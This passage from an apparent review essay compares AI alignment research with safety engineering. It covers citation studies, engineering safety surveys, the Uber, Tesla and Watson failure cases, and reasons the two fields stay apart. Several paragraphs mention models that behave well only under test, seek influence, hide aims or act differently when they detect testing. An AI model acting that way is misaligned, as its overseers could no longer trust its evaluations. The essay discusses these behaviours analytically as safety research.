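which matches the published figure without any separate category for mixed authors. If the count covers only the 1,233 safety specialists and 1,003 ethics specialists, random pairing would give about 50%. The specialists clearly do keep to their own field, but the result may not describe everyone else.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network and would appear between any two groups in it.

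*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses a language model to score how far each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. It classifies 95.4% as disengaged. It describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the same lowest score if it never mentions the other field. There may have been no reason to mention ethics in a proof about noisy labels. Nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual without the same measurement for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

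None of these figures measures the gap between alignment and safety engineering. Roytburg and Miller's study covers conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and trustworthy AI, but not safety engineers' own conferences, such as the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. A proper measurement would count the citations between the two communities' papers and compare that count with the number expected if citations were random.

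### What the engineering surveys leave out

Mohseni and colleagues list five open safety challenges for machine learning: specifying the design, making the implementation transparent, testing and verifying the system, ensuring performance and robustness, and monitoring the system in use. Their list leaves out models that behave well only under test, seek resources or influence their task doesn't require, or have abilities nobody looked for. They come closest when they warn that poor specification can lead to unintended functions.

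Tambon and colleagues devote a chapter to reinforcement learning, where one might expect these subjects. They describe three ways to make it safer: adding a layer that blocks unsafe actions, estimating what the system doesn't know, and proving that a controller stays within limits. In one simulated lane-merging experiment, a correction and a final collision check reduced crashes to almost zero. These methods work well if engineers know what counts as unsafe. Engineers can easily define a collision, but not an attempt to mislead the people running a test. Tambon and colleagues warn that engineers often can't list the safe states in advance, but the warning is about complicated surroundings, not a system that works against the engineers.

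The omission does no harm for most of the systems in these surveys. A network that finds lane markings can only output a set of lines and has no means of acquiring influence. The omission matters once a car or robot contains a general-purpose model that can plan and use language.

### What the alignment agenda left out

Raji and Dobbe took three problems from *Concrete Problems*, found a real failure that seemed to fit each, and asked what the problem's definition missed.

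Raji and Dobbe discuss two fatal crashes under safe exploration, the problem of preventing harm while a system is still learning. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the test driver wasn't watching the road, which resembles a known research problem, that of the absent supervisor. Uber did have a second layer of supervision, since managers could review recordings of their drivers, but they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe call the company's poor safety culture the official cause, but the investigators listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe are still right that a better learning algorithm wouldn't have made managers check the recordings.

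Alignment researchers study how to build systems that accept human interruption. The Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash allowed this, since the driver could have taken over at any time. The driver did not take over because of overreliance on the automation, a problem that aviation researchers have studied for decades.

The third case concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so developers trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The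 centre closed the programme before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. The system needed maintenance because medical knowledge changed after training, and better supervision during training wouldn't have solved that.

Raji and Dobbe also object that *Concrete Problems* defines an accident as a harmful departure from what the designer intended, which leaves out harm from a system that works as intended. Their example is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations. A customer sued over the loss of privacy. The release served the company's purpose, so it would not count as an accident under this definition. A hazard analysis would catch this kind of harm more easily, because engineers start it by asking who could be hurt.

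Ashmore and colleagues, by contrast, treat maintenance as part of safety. They compare updating a learned model with loading new software onto an aircraft, where engineers have to detect corrupted or incomplete files, check that the new version works with the surrounding systems, and prevent accidental updates. One solution is to run two identical channels and update one while the other stays in control. A manufacturer with thousands of vehicles might also release an update gradually to measure its effects, which raises the ethical question of who should receive it first. Ashmore and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: what a system should record so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, and how to control the variety of versions across a fleet. An AI company faces all of these questions when it replaces a model used by millions of people.

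The engineering surveys are also weak on human behaviour. Huang and colleagues give it a few paragraphs near the end and say that researchers have hardly explored how users could make a network more trustworthy. Mohseni and colleagues leave the design of user interfaces outside their main taxonomy. Over-reliance on automation is a familiar subject in aviation, but engineers who turned to neural networks mostly left it out.

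### Why the gaps exist

One possible explanation is that the groups publish in different places. Juric and colleagues note that much interesting work on AI safety appears only as preprints or blog posts, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had decided not to publish most of its research. This makes the work harder to find, but the four works in the table were all freely available online, and Ashmore and colleagues cite dozens of preprints.

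Funding may also explain some of the differences in what the surveys cite. Britain's defence ministry helped pay for Huang's survey and employed Ashmore, another survey's first author, while Tambon's project had support from Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier. Such funders want methods for vehicles and aircraft. On the alignment side, Roytburg and Miller point to the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Funding probably affects which problems researchers choose, but it doesn't predict very well which work they cite. Mohseni's survey cites the most alignment research, even though four of its six authors, including the lead author, worked at NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in driverless cars.

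Legal duties explain more of the omissions. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell its product without approval, so its engineers study what the authority will ask about, and no authority has asked whether a runway detector is deceiving its testers. AI developers have had few comparable duties to analyse hazards or keep maintenance records. Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example supports this explanation, because American law protects video records unusually well, which gave customers grounds to sue. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would otherwise have been so willing to compromise, and note that platforms have done little about screen addiction, which carries less legal risk. Legal duties don't explain every omission, since aviation takes human error very seriously and the surveys still contain little about it.

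Beliefs about the future of AI probably explain why the engineering surveys leave out work on deception and power-seeking. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues wrote that machine learning was far from human-like intelligence and that none of its successful applications was safety-critical. Someone who believes this has little reason to worry about a model deceiving its testers. A year later, Juric and colleagues expected AI to surpass people and concluded that value alignment was the most important long-term subject, because other guarantees would be hard to maintain against a more capable system with conflicting goals.

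If this explanation is right, engineers should pay more attention to alignment as models improve, and so far they have. Mohseni's 2022 revision cites more alignment work than the earlier surveys, Huang turned to language models in 2023, and Feakins and colleagues included deceptive alignment in their 2026 safety case. But the alignment literature also grew in those years, so engineers had more to cite whatever they believed.

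### Attempts to connect the fields

Some researchers have tried to bring the groups together in person. The AI Safety Landscape meetings of 2019 and 2020 aimed to produce a shared overview of the subject. SafeAI, a workshop held alongside a large AI conference, published a 2019 survey of the AI characteristics that matter for safety, which Mohseni and colleagues later cited.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions with reviewers from both safety and ethics, and tests that combine the two fields' standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious in their 2026 study. They distinguish between connecting communities, world views and problems, and argue only for connecting problems. People who disagree about which risks matter most can still work on the same technical question. Both proposals could also apply to engineers.

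Huang and colleagues raise a problem that both groups plausibly share. They ask how evidence about a single network could support a claim about the whole system, such as a probability above 99% that it will work correctly for the next 100 days. If failures on different days are independent, the daily failure rate can be at most about 0.01%. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 days (82 years) without a failure. Both groups therefore need ways to combine tests with other evidence, whether the system is a car or an AI agent that manages a company's computers.

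A shared vocabulary would help too. Tambon and colleagues describe the US Federal Aviation Administration's *overarching properties*, which replace a long list of required activities with three conditions. *Intent* means the defined behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means the system does what the definition requires in foreseeable conditions. *Acceptability* means nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety.

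Alignment problems fit these conditions well. A badly chosen reward violates intent, an agent that runs past the coin when somebody moves it violates correctness, and a hidden aim violates acceptability. Aircraft engineers could recognise all three failures without learning a new theory. But the scheme includes no method for detecting them, and Tambon and colleagues report that the scheme is hard to enforce because it lacks clear criteria, and that few people seem to use it.

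### Is the separation a sensible division of labour?

Specialists can't read everything, and an engineer who has to certify a runway detector gains little from a paper on deceptive models. A researcher looking for hidden aims in a language model can likewise do without the rules for aircraft maintenance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate groups can pursue different ideas without having to compromise, and that avoiding each other's disputes can protect their funding and let them concentrate on concrete goals.

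Researchers in each field may rediscover what those in the other already know. Greenblatt's criticism of safety cases, for example, largely repeats Haddon-Cave's. Researchers in both fields may also overlook problems that span the two.

The division therefore works for systems whose possible failures all fall within one field, but not for a car in which a language model interprets the passenger's orders. The car's engineers need to know how people misuse automation, how to update a fleet safely, and that the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Neither group's surveys would tell them about all the hazards.
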